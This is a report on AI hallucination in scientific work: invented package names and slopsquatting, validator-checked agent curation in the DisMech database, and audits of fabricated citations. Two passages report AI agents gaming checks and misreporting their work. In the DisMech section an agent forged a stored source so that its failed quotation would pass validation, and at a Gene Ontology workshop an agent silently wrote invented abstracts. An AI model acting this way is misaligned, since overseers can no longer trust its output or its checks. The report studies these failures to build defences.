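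The two studies are only loosely comparable. Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines, and did not ask the models to list packages. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their fabrication rates look lower. On the other hand, the models could not query a registry, and a programming agent that does so may invent far fewer packages.

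Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, did not exist. This matters to laboratories that run a small model on their own computers to keep patient data private.

Rates vary between studies partly because the studies count differently. In the test of eight models, the Python rate rises to 32.3% if modules that come with Python count as invented packages. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct import lines as invented packages. Removing these and other false positives lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

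### When somebody registers an invented name

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models keep inventing, uploads malicious code and waits for people to install it. PyPI and npm let anybody publish a package and do not review first uploads. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the term to an April 2025 conversation about registries' logs of failed lookups. Those logs show which missing packages people are trying to install, so registry staff could use them to find the names most at risk.

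*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, describes the best-known early demonstration, which was harmless. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the name huggingface-cli, which models had been recommending, and another package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In March 2024, Lanyado reported that huggingface-cli had received over 30,000 genuine downloads in three months.

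*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that it is unclear what caused them. People could have made this mistake without a chatbot. The real huggingface-cli command comes with a package called huggingface_hub, so anyone who assumed that the two names matched would have typed the wrong package name.

Lanyado also found the install command in the instructions for a published research code repository from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The AI Incident Database identifies the repository as GraphTranslator. Anyone who followed those instructions would have run whatever code the owner of the package name had uploaded.

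A later case shows how a single invented name can spread. Charlie Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the npm name react-codeshift to a batch of 47 AI-written skill files added to a GitHub repository on October 17, 2025. Skill files are instructions that a programming agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of the 47 files included instructions to run react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

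By January 2026, the command was in 237 repositories, and all the copies came from the same source. About 100 of the repositories were forks (copies of a whole repository) that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

The command used npx, a tool that downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it. It prompts for confirmation first, but an agent or a hurried user may agree. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on January 14, 2026 and uploaded a harmless placeholder. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes mainly to registry mirrors and security scanners. After that, it had between one and four a day.

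Eriksen argues that the later downloads came from agents following the skill files, because downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero. That is plausible, but the published figures show only 12 downloads over the following five days, and there is no way to tell from download counts whether they came from agents, people or late scanners. The case is better evidence of how an unchecked name gets copied than of how often agents act on it.

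Churilov found that of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models wrote them, 25 were on a registry about six months later. One had carried malware, and another was an openly declared name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, so the number of attacks is unknown.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. A list of these names was accidentally public for six months. Churilov found no sign that this led to more registrations, although the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries took them down.

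### Evidence from scientific code

In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write R and Python code for four prediction tasks, such as estimating the length of a pregnancy from gene activity in the mother's blood. Some scripts failed because they tried to load packages that did not exist. Others called functions incorrectly or selected variables that were not in the data.

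Four of the models completed no task in either language. The other four succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts in R and 7 of 16 in Python, where none could load and prepare the gene activity data. The researchers suggest that R had an advantage here because the guides that accompany Bioconductor packages contain example code for this archive. They do not say how many failures each type of error caused, so the study confirms that models invent packages in biomedical code but does not give a rate.

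Models often write good code for common tasks. In *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, six free chatbots each wrote an R script for a volcano plot, and all six scripts ran and produced the expected figure. The same chatbots converted only 5% of human gene symbols to the correct Ensembl numbers. A working script therefore isn't evidence that the identifiers inside it are correct, as Tang's plot also showed.

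R users have some protection from slopsquatting because people review new packages before CRAN or Bioconductor publishes them. But a failed installation in R does not prove that the package is invented. The standard command, `install.packages()`, searches CRAN by default, so it reports real Bioconductor packages such as DESeq2 as unavailable. An analyst who gets this message should search Bioconductor before asking the model for another name.

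In R, `library()` stops with an error if a package is missing, but `require()` only prints a warning and returns `FALSE`. A script that uses `require()` without checking the result keeps running until it needs something from the missing package.

Some research tools install packages automatically. *Leveraging large language models for data analysis automation* describes mergen, an R package that sends an analyst's question to a model and runs the code the model returns. One of its functions finds the dependencies named in the code and installs them. If the model invents a package name and nobody reads the code first, mergen passes that name to the installer.

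### Checking packages before installation

Looking a name up in the registry catches packages that do not exist, but not packages that somebody has registered under an invented name. For example, a lookup would now find react-codeshift, an invented name that has since been registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names hallucinated by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. The test included prompts designed to provoke errors, so the share may differ for ordinary requests.

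Users therefore need to check that a package is the one they want. The safest method is to copy the install command from the project's own documentation. If the documentation is hard to find, the publisher's name and the date of the first release are useful clues. Eriksen recommends reviewing skill files as carefully as code, since agents execute the commands in them.

An organisation can set up its installers to reject any package that is not on an allowlist, which is a list of approved packages. Unlike a list of every name in a registry, an allowlist does not automatically include a package that an attacker has just uploaded. Spracklen and colleagues consider even a curated list a crude solution because somebody has to keep it up to date.

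Popularity can help decide which packages go on the allowlist. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that module names appearing in hundreds of AI-written code snippets were all real, and that each invented name appeared fewer than 50 times. But many specialised research packages have few users, so a popularity threshold would block some that scientists need.

A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency in a project, usually with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. The installer can then refuse a package whose contents have changed. This protects the project from later tampering and helps other researchers reproduce the analysis. But if someone first installs a malicious package by mistake, the lockfile will record it and every other computer that uses the lockfile will install it too, so somebody should review each new entry.

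Some methods can also reduce the number of invented names. Giving models retrieved information about packages lowered the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on answers with valid packages, which cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes, to eliminate invented ones altogether. Even if this works perfectly, a package that exists may still be unsafe or unsuitable.

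Another approach is to have the model choose settings for code that people have already written. *REDAC* (De Filippis, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for analysing gene activity that turns a user's request into structured settings for a fixed R workflow. The model can still choose the wrong setting, but it cannot add an invented function to the workflow. The tool also offers experienced users new R code written by a model, which needs the usual checks.

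### Tests with known answers

None of these checks would catch the mistake in the hospital example, which uses a real function from a real package. To catch it, the analyst can test the code on a small dataset and compare the output with the correct result, worked out by hand. The dataset must be one where the argument changes the result. If all three hospitals had the same number of patients, both versions of the code would return 8 and the test would pass.

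*Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* recommends containers, which bundle a program with its dependencies, and package managers such as Bioconda, a collection of biological software. It also recommends testing generated code on representative data. These tests will expose many crashes and formatting problems, but they will reveal a wrong number only if somebody knows the correct value.

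*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind in a simulation of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, trapped in a damaged material. An agent left out the term for tritium that escapes as the damage heals, so the simulation overestimated how much stayed trapped. The paper the agent was working from had omitted the same term. Critical human review and extensive testing found the error, which automated checks alone had missed.

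The expected answer therefore has to come from a source independent of the code, such as a hand calculation or an experiment. If a model writes the hospital code and then creates a test from the code's output, the test will store 8 as the correct answer.

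## A disease database drafted by AI agents

Checking every record against an outside source can protect a database from invented identifiers. DisMech, the Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base, does this on a large scale. It is a public database of how diseases produce their symptoms, step by step, and programming agents write most of it. Its developers belong to the Monarch Initiative, a research group that links data on genes, symptoms and diseases.

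In a February talk, *DisMech*, Mungall and Caufield (2026) put the database at 496 disorders. By July 29, the database listed 1,635. *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, an unfinished draft whose first author is Christopher Mungall of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the fullest account of how the team checks this material. The team has not carried out its planned evaluation.

### Why the team does not rely on reading every entry

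The usual safeguard for AI-written records is to have a curator approve each one. The DisMech team argues in the draft that curators tend to end up approving records without checking them. Curators are told to review an entry but not what to check, and free text is slow to verify. Agents also write faster than people can compare entries with the original papers. A quick read doesn't help much, because an invented code looks like a real one.

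The draft has no data on how often this happens, and its citation for the claim is still a placeholder. But the concern is reasonable given the amount of material. The database contains 138,867 quotations, according to DisMech's register of design decisions. At two minutes each, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to check them all against their sources.

The team calls its alternative "human-regulating-the-loop". People write the rules, and deterministic validators enforce them. These programs check each record against an authoritative source by fixed rules, without a language model. The agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, submit their work as pull requests (proposed changes), which must pass the required checks before they join the database.

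According to DisMech's *Disclaimer*, people still review pull requests before they are merged, but they do not check every statement line by line. A language model also reviews pull requests, but its comments are only advisory. Some routine weekly changes can enter the database automatically once they pass the required checks.

### Structure

Agents have to write each entry in a fixed structure, which the team defined with LinkML, a language for describing data. Part of an entry might look like this, with placeholders for the PubMed number and quotation.

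```yaml
phenotypes:
  - name: Hypotonia
    frequency: FREQUENT
    phenotype_term:
      preferred_term: Hypotonia
      term:
        id: HP:0001324
        label: Hypotonia
    evidence:
      - reference: PMID:12345678
        supports: SUPPORT
        snippet: "Most patients had hypotonia from birth."
```

The first validator checks that required fields are present and that each value has an allowed form. If an agent wrote "often" instead of `FREQUENT`, for example, the entry would fail. In the team's experience, this check catches more agent errors than any other, because agents often have the right idea but write it in the wrong form. It runs first because it uses the fewest resources, and the other checks run only if the entry passes.

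The structure makes the later checks possible. Unlike a sentence such as "low muscle tone is common in this disease", the example entry has a code to look up and a quotation to compare with a source, both in fields where a program can find them.

An entry can pass this check with a lot missing, because many fields are optional. In July 2026, 94.7% of the steps in DisMech's disease mechanisms had their own evidence, but only 47.1% of the causal links between steps did. Evidence that two things happen in a disease does not show that one causes the other. The quotation check also cannot reject a link that has no quotation.

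### Code and label

The draft explains the second validator using a mistake in the example entry, which pairs hypotonia with the code HP:0001324. That is a real HPO code, but its official label is "Muscle weakness". The code for hypotonia is HP:0001252. Hypotonia means low muscle tone, or unusually little resistance when somebody else moves a limb. It often occurs with muscle weakness, but the two are different findings.

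| Test | Result for HP:0001324 labelled "Hypotonia" |
|---|---|
| Does the code have the right format? | Pass |
| Does the code exist in the HPO? | Pass |
| Does it belong to the part of the HPO that describes abnormalities? | Pass |
| Does the label match the official one? | Fail |

If the entry contained only the code, a program could run just the first three tests, and the mistake would enter the database. Diagnostic software that compared patients with the entry would then look for weak muscles instead of low muscle tone.

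The label catches the error because it records what the agent meant. Models recall names far better than codes, so a wrong code will often appear with the right name. An error passes the check only if the agent writes a wrong code with that code's official label. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails* recommends pairing codes with labels because two facts that must agree are harder to fake than one plausible code. The label check is especially important for Gene Ontology, where most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes for other terms.

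A failed label test means that the code and label don't match, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. If the paper describes hypotonia, the agent should change the code. Changing the label to "Muscle weakness" would also pass validation, but the entry would still give the wrong symptom. LinkML recommends returning error messages to the model so that it can try again, which makes this false repair possible. A reviewer who sees that an agent changed the label after an error should check the source.

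DisMech has a separate field, `preferred_term`, where agents can use more specific clinical wording without altering the official label. The label test does not cover that field, so a reader may see "Hypotonia" on the page while software uses the code for muscle weakness.

The same method works for other identifiers. AI4Curation recommends pairing a gene's HGNC number with its symbol and a PubMed number with the article's title. For example, HGNC:1100 is BRCA1 and HGNC:1101 is BRCA2, so only the symbol would reveal a mistake in the last digit. The method is harder to apply when the issuing database has no good lookup service or changes quickly.

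DisMech recently extended its title check to datasets. The team compared its titles for Gene Expression Omnibus records with the archive's own, and 30 of 951 did not match. The mismatched titles were paraphrases or replacements, and they don't show that the accessions were wrong. The team corrected all 30, so a future mismatch will be easier to investigate.

The second validator checks only codes from ontologies on an approved list. A code from any other ontology produces a warning but does not fail, so an agent could invent a code with an unlisted prefix and get it past this check. The simplest fix would be to reject unlisted prefixes.

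When no suitable code exists for a treatment, the team's rule is to leave the code out and describe the treatment in words. Agents have less reason to invent a code if they are allowed to leave the field empty. In July 2026, DisMech replaced one treatment vocabulary with another, and seven of the old terms, including one for wearing glasses, had no equivalent in the new one.

### Quotation

The third validator checks the evidence. When an agent cites a paper, a separate program downloads and stores the abstract. The validator then checks that the agent's quotation appears in the stored text as an unbroken run of characters.

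This test catches invented PubMed numbers, most of which pass an existence check because they lead to real papers on other subjects. A quotation of more than a few words will almost never appear in an unrelated abstract, so a wrong number fails the test. Mungall and Caufield estimate that deep-research tools, which search the literature and write reports, get about 15% of PubMed numbers wrong, but they do not explain how they measured this.

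The validator's matching allows some differences in the text, according to its documentation, although the draft describes it as completely literal. LinkML's *How It Works* explains that the program first converts both texts to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and deletes anything in square brackets. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program looks for each part separately. The table applies these rules to a paper whose abstract contains "MUC1 oncoprotein blocks nuclear targeting of c-Abl".

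| Quotation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| muc1 oncoprotein blocks nuclear targeting | Pass | Capital letters do not matter |
| MUC1 [mucin 1] oncoprotein blocks nuclear targeting | Pass | The program ignores the bracketed note |
| MUC1 oncoprotein ... c-Abl | Pass | Both parts are in the abstract |
| MUC1 oncoprotein prevents nuclear targeting | Fail | "Prevents" is a paraphrase |
| MUC-1 oncoprotein blocks nuclear targeting | Fail | The hyphen becomes a space, and "muc 1" is not "muc1" |

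The last row is a false alarm, and LinkML's tutorial contains a similar one. Another false alarm occurs when a quotation has "CO2" and the source has "CO₂". LinkML's repair tool gives each correction a confidence score from 0 to 1. It automatically makes corrections that score 0.95 or above and recommends deleting the quotation if the score is below 0.50.

A genuine quotation can also fail if it comes from the body of a paper, because the validator has only the abstract for most PubMed numbers. The error message includes this explanation, but an agent may still replace a well-supported claim with one it can quote from an abstract.

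The validator passes 133,610 of DisMech's 138,867 quotations (96.2%). The team's register does not record why the other 5,257 do not pass. Some may be invented, but others may be accurate quotations that differ in formatting or come from text the validator does not have.

A quotation can also pass and still misrepresent its source. Suppose an abstract contains the sentence "We found no evidence that the variant causes seizures." The quotation "the variant causes seizures" passes because it is an exact substring. Ellipses create a similar problem. If an abstract reports that drug A had no effect and drug B reduced seizures, "drug A ... reduced seizures" passes because both parts appear in the abstract. Requiring whole sentences would prevent both errors, though some sentences make sense only with the one before them.

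Very short quotations prove little, since two or three letters match almost any paper. The validator always rejects blank quotations. It can also enforce a minimum length, but this setting is off unless someone turns it on for a database.

### What the checks catch

The team has seen agents make most of the mistakes in the next table. The middle column gives the check for each mistake, and the last column shows how reliable that check is.

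| Failure | Check | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the wrong form | Structure | Yes |
| Invented ontology code | Ontology term | Yes, for listed ontologies |
| Real code with the wrong label | Ontology term | Yes |
| Term from the wrong ontology | Rule in the structure | Yes |
| PubMed number that does not exist | Download of the source | Yes |
| Invented or paraphrased quotation | Quotation | Yes |
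| Quotation from a different paper | Quotation | Yes |
| Fabricated copy of a source | Format of the stored file | Partly |
| Animal study labelled as human evidence | Model and human review | Needs judgment |
| Claim about how common a symptom is, with evidence only that it occurs | Model and human review | Needs judgment |
| Removal of evidence against a claim | Comparison with the old version, then review | Needs judgment |
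| Research about the wrong disease | Model and human review | Needs judgment |
| Real quotation from an irrelevant paper | Model and human review | Needs judgment |

The last row describes the most serious limitation. If an agent listed the hair-loss gene LIPH as a cause of cerebral palsy because one participant in a study had a harmful variant, the agent could quote the study exactly and pass every check. According to the draft, model and human reviewers have sometimes missed such errors.

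Research about the wrong disease poses a similar problem, because all the identifiers can be valid. Mungall and Caufield describe a case in which a deep-research tool was asked about a very rare disorder caused by faults in the gene LIPT2 and returned material about another disease. Quotations taken from that material would still match their sources. The team now has agents confirm which disease a research report describes before using it. For very rare disorders, Mungall and Caufield found it more reliable to start from PubMed and OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders.

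Sometimes an agent quotes a relevant sentence from a paper that did not produce the finding. DisMech's *The Evidence Model* describes a study of chick embryos whose introduction mentions that babies with a certain condition die around birth because their chests are too small. An agent quoted that sentence as evidence about human patients. Labelling the evidence as an animal study would imply that the finding about babies came from chicks, and labelling it as a human study would misdescribe the paper. The team added an optional field that records whether a quoted sentence reports the paper's own result, background from elsewhere or a review of other work.

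Agents can also misjudge how specific a term should be. A correct but very broad code, such as the one for any abnormality of the kidney, passes every test. DisMech now requires agents to give a reason whenever they use one of 56 broad HPO terms, for instance that the source gives no more detail. The team decided not to score narrower terms higher, because this would push agents to choose terms that the source does not support.

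A scheduled audit now uses a model to judge whether each quotation supports its claim. The model labels each pair as a match, partial match or mismatch, and curators can use the labels to decide what to recheck. The audit never changes an entry by itself. This is a sensible use for a fallible model, since a false alarm takes a curator a few minutes to dismiss and a correct alarm may expose an error that no fixed rule could find.

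These limits complicate the team's case against human review. The remaining errors take the most time and expertise to find, and they are left to reviewers who, the team argues, cannot keep up. The validators do reduce the reviewers' work, because nobody has to check codes or search for quotations. The planned evaluation will have to determine whether reviewers use the time saved to read the papers.

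### When the stored source is wrong

In one incident, an agent's quotation failed the third check. The agent then fabricated the stored copy of the source so that it contained the quotation, and the entry passed. The validator had worked as designed, but the agent had written both of the texts it compared.

A validator is only as reliable as the records it checks against, including the local copies of ontologies that the second validator uses.

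In response, the team made a rule that only the download program may create or change stored sources, and added a test for malformed or suspicious files. Neither measure verifies that the stored text matches the original. An internal review by DisMech found that an early version of the draft had called the stored sources impossible to fabricate, even though the project's settings did not prevent agents from editing them. The current version corrects this.

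The draft proposes downloading sources again and comparing them with the stored copies, either for a sample or for every file that changes. Checking every changed file would protect better, because a fabricated source has to enter the database as a new or edited file. A sample would still be useful for the 31,623 sources that DisMech had already stored by July 2026. A person would have to review the mismatches, because some will only reflect publishers' corrections to abstracts. The draft also proposes blocking agents from writing to the folder of stored sources wherever the software allows it.

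According to the internal review, the incident has no traceable record and nobody has counted similar attempts. The incident shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### The planned evaluation

The draft gives no detection rates for the checks. The team plans to start with correct records, introduce one known error into each and run every check on them, including review by experts who do not know which records contain errors. This would measure how many errors of each type a check catches, how many correct records it rejects and how long the review takes.

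A second study would review the agents' past pull requests and have experts check a sample of the claims that entered the database. Its results would matter more to users than those from planting errors to see what the validators can catch, because only an audit of accepted claims can show how many wrong ones got through.

No results from either study appear to have been published by early December 2026. Without them, the strongest support for the validators is logical. A program that compares a label with the official one will catch every mismatch, if it runs and its copy of the ontology is correct. The internal review treats the broader claim, that the system becomes safer as agents improve, as a hypothesis. Better agents should invent fewer codes, but they may also write more convincing misreadings of real papers.

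### Agents at the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology (GO), which is much older than DisMech and relies on professional curators, has also begun to use agents. One of them, dragon-ai-agent, helps develop the ontology itself and is named after DRAGON-AI, a method for drafting new terms. Manda describes a test on ten ontologies in which experts found DRAGON-AI's definitions largely acceptable but slightly worse than those written by humans. Specialists were better at noticing subtle mistakes, which is a reason to keep them involved in review.

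In April 2026, GO held a four-hour workshop to teach 37 participants to use Claude Code. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents could search PubMed and look up ontology terms. When participants practised editing models of biological pathways, the agents worked on a test server so they could not change the real database.

In one exercise, participants asked the agent to add abstracts to a table that already contained PubMed IDs. Many noticed that the abstracts were plausible but not the real ones. The organisers later read the logs and found that the connection to PubMed had sometimes failed. The agent had then switched to another service, which returned incomplete text, and had written the rest itself without telling anyone.

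The organisers had left validators out of the workshop to keep it simple, because they expected the lookup tools to be enough. They now recommend that an agent look up identifiers instead of recalling them, and that a deterministic validator check the result before the agent finishes its turn. This is practical advice, not a formal GO policy on AI contributions.

The participants spotted the false abstracts, which is also some evidence for human review. But they were specialists looking at a short table during a training session, which is much easier than approving thousands of entries. A validator that downloaded the abstracts from PubMed itself could have done the same job on a table of any length.

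## Non-existent citations in published papers

DisMech's validators download the abstract of every cited paper before an entry can be added to the database. Most journals have no comparable step, so a reference that a language model invented can be published if no author, reviewer or editor looks it up.

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a manuscript posted before peer review), but it named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the dental paper's authors had used ChatGPT to help find literature. One of them said that a language model had suggested the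 reference and that it did not affect the paper's conclusions. The journal corrected the paper in March.

Two teams published large audits of fabricated references in May 2026, and their totals seem hard to reconcile. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered four collections of papers in 2025. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University reported in *The Lancet* finding 4,046 in just over three years of biomedical papers.

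### Counting unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

A program extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from the scholarly databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second search with cleaned-up titles reduced that to 1.54%. The researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted any that had a clear record there or that several papers had cited.

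Not all of the remaining unmatched references are fabricated. Some cite real works that the databases do not cover, and others have titles that the program misread. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that share as the normal error rate and count only the excess. The example below uses made-up numbers.

| | A month in 2022 | A month in 2025 |
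|---|---|---|
| References checked | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Unmatched | 1,200 (1.2%) | 3,200 (1.6%) |
| Expected from ordinary errors, at 1.2% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Excess | 0 | 800 (0.4%) |

An estimated 800 references in the 2025 month are fabricated, but nobody can tell which of the 3,200 they are. The actual calculation uses a regression but follows the same principle.

The estimate is sensitive to the baseline. If ordinary errors had risen from 1.2% to 1.3% for some unrelated reason, they would account for 2,600 of the unmatched references and the estimate would fall by a quarter, to 600. The stable rate before 2023 makes a gradual drift unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change that began in 2023, such as more citations to works that the databases cover poorly.

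Other features of the method lower the estimate. A reference with a real title counts as matched even if its authors and journal are invented. An invented title can also pass the Google Scholar step if enough papers have copied it. For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound.

### Rates in the four collections

| Collection | Papers checked | References checked (millions) | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 (%) | Estimated number, August 2025 |
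|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the monthly total because it is so large. The researchers checked only a random 10% of its papers, so the 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive, since 0.27% of a month's references in the sample would be fewer than 1,000. Papers in the sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers.

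The monthly estimates end in August 2025. The annual total of 146,932 assumes that the trends continued until December.

Most affected papers have only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN's increases were larger in both groups, at 7.4 and 2.0 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few careless authors cannot explain the rise. They think models produce lists of mostly real references with some invented ones, and many authors copy from these lists without checking every item.

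### Who cites invented papers and who gets the credit

When studying the authors, Zhao and colleagues did not know which unmatched references were fabricated, so they gave each unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated. In the example above, that probability would be 800 out of 3,200, or 25%.

Suppose authors whose papers had unmatched references had, on average, 15% fewer earlier publications than authors with similar papers. Suppose also that a quarter of them had cited invented works, and that the rest had made only ordinary errors and had published as much as the comparison group. That quarter would then account for the whole gap, so they must have had 60% fewer earlier publications on average. The researchers' regression separates the two groups in a similar way.

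Last authors, often the senior members of their teams, who cited invented works had published fewer papers by 2022 than comparable authors. The difference was 62.1% on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. Papers with one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented citations, perhaps because fewer people could notice the mistake.

By 2025, the gap in output had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models have helped inexperienced or careless researchers publish much more. That may be true, but people with few papers in 2022 were often just starting their careers, so their output would probably have grown faster than that of established researchers anyway.

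The fabricated references tend to credit well-known people. On arXiv, their listed authors were 22.2% less likely to match any real author's profile than those in genuine references. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable genuine references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

The real references in affected papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models steer researchers towards famous names even when the recommended paper exists. Alternatively, newcomers to a field may cite its best-known authors whether or not they use a model.

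### What moderators and journals remove

arXiv's moderators reject some manuscripts before they appear. In a set of 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the estimated share of fabricated references reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate among accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got through. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they mostly stop invented references by rejecting papers that have other problems.

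Authors, reviewers and editors removed few fabricated references from preprints before journal publication. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

Other evidence suggests that publishers stop a large share of fake references before publication. Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many potential problems in submissions as in publications. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

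Both findings can be true, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals later published. Journals may reject many manuscripts that contain invented references, but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

A journal's standing is only a limited guide to its rate of non-existent citations. In PubMed Central, rates were markedly higher in the lowest-impact tenth of journals and markedly lower in the top tenth. Among the rest, they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

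### The audit in *The Lancet*

*AI催生生物医学科研危机* (Lin Zichen, 2026) reports that Topaz started the other audit after a journal editor caught an invented reference in a commentary. A chatbot that Topaz was using to polish the text had inserted it. Topaz knew that models invent references and checked the citations, but missed the fake one.

The team examined 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 1, 2023 and February 18, 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had an identifier the team could check.

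CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a program that checked references by fetching the record each identifier led to and comparing it with the citation. When the two disagreed, filters removed false alarms such as abbreviated titles. For the remaining mismatches, the program searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error (a real paper with a mismatched identifier) if it found the work, and a fabricated reference if it found nothing in any of the four.

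The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| January 1 to February 18, 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The twelvefold increase that news reports often mention refers to the last column. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

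The checker's precision was 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated may be genuine works. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the checker finds. The total could therefore be far too low, even though most individual findings are right.

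As in the other audit, most affected papers had few fabricated references; 2,564 had one or two, and 246 had three or more. The worst was a 2025 paper about a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. Topaz told Lin that reviews have longer reference lists and that authors are especially likely to use AI when summarising literature. Longer lists could explain the entire difference. If reviews cite twice as many works as other papers, a reference in a review is less likely to be fabricated than one in another paper. The higher rate per paper still matters, because doctors and people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

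According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Many of these papers were about a year old or less, and the publishers may not have known about the problem. But other papers were already citing some of the invented works.

### Why the totals differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found in three years. The different periods explain little of this gap. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August works out to about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 27 times the 51.3 that Topaz's team reported in the *Lancet* for the last quarter of 2025.

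The most likely reason is that Topaz's team could check only references with an identifier. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes these as references with a DOI or PubMed number, while Practical Neurology mentions only PubMed numbers. Either way, the audit left out 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total.

Invented references are probably much more common in that 23%. Authors rarely type PubMed numbers into their reference lists. Publishers and archives usually add them by matching each reference to a database, and an invented paper has no record to match.

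A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suggested that many of the fabricated references in the audit had an identifier only because matching software had confused them with real papers. The reader also found a 2025 materials science article with nine apparently invented references, one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and the others to pairs of similarly common names. None of the nine DOIs resolved.

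The excluded references could account for the gap. There were about 760,000 of them per month, so if 1.1% were fabricated, that would come to more than 8,140. Checking a sample would be the simplest way to find out, but nobody appears to have done so.

The audits also count different things.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the total represents | Unmatched references above the earlier rate | Individual references that the checker classed as fabricated |
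| Invented title with no identifier | Included | Left out |
| Real title with invented authors | Left out | Left out |
| Real work missing from the databases | Included if such cases have become more common | Mostly left out, because the reference needs an identifier |
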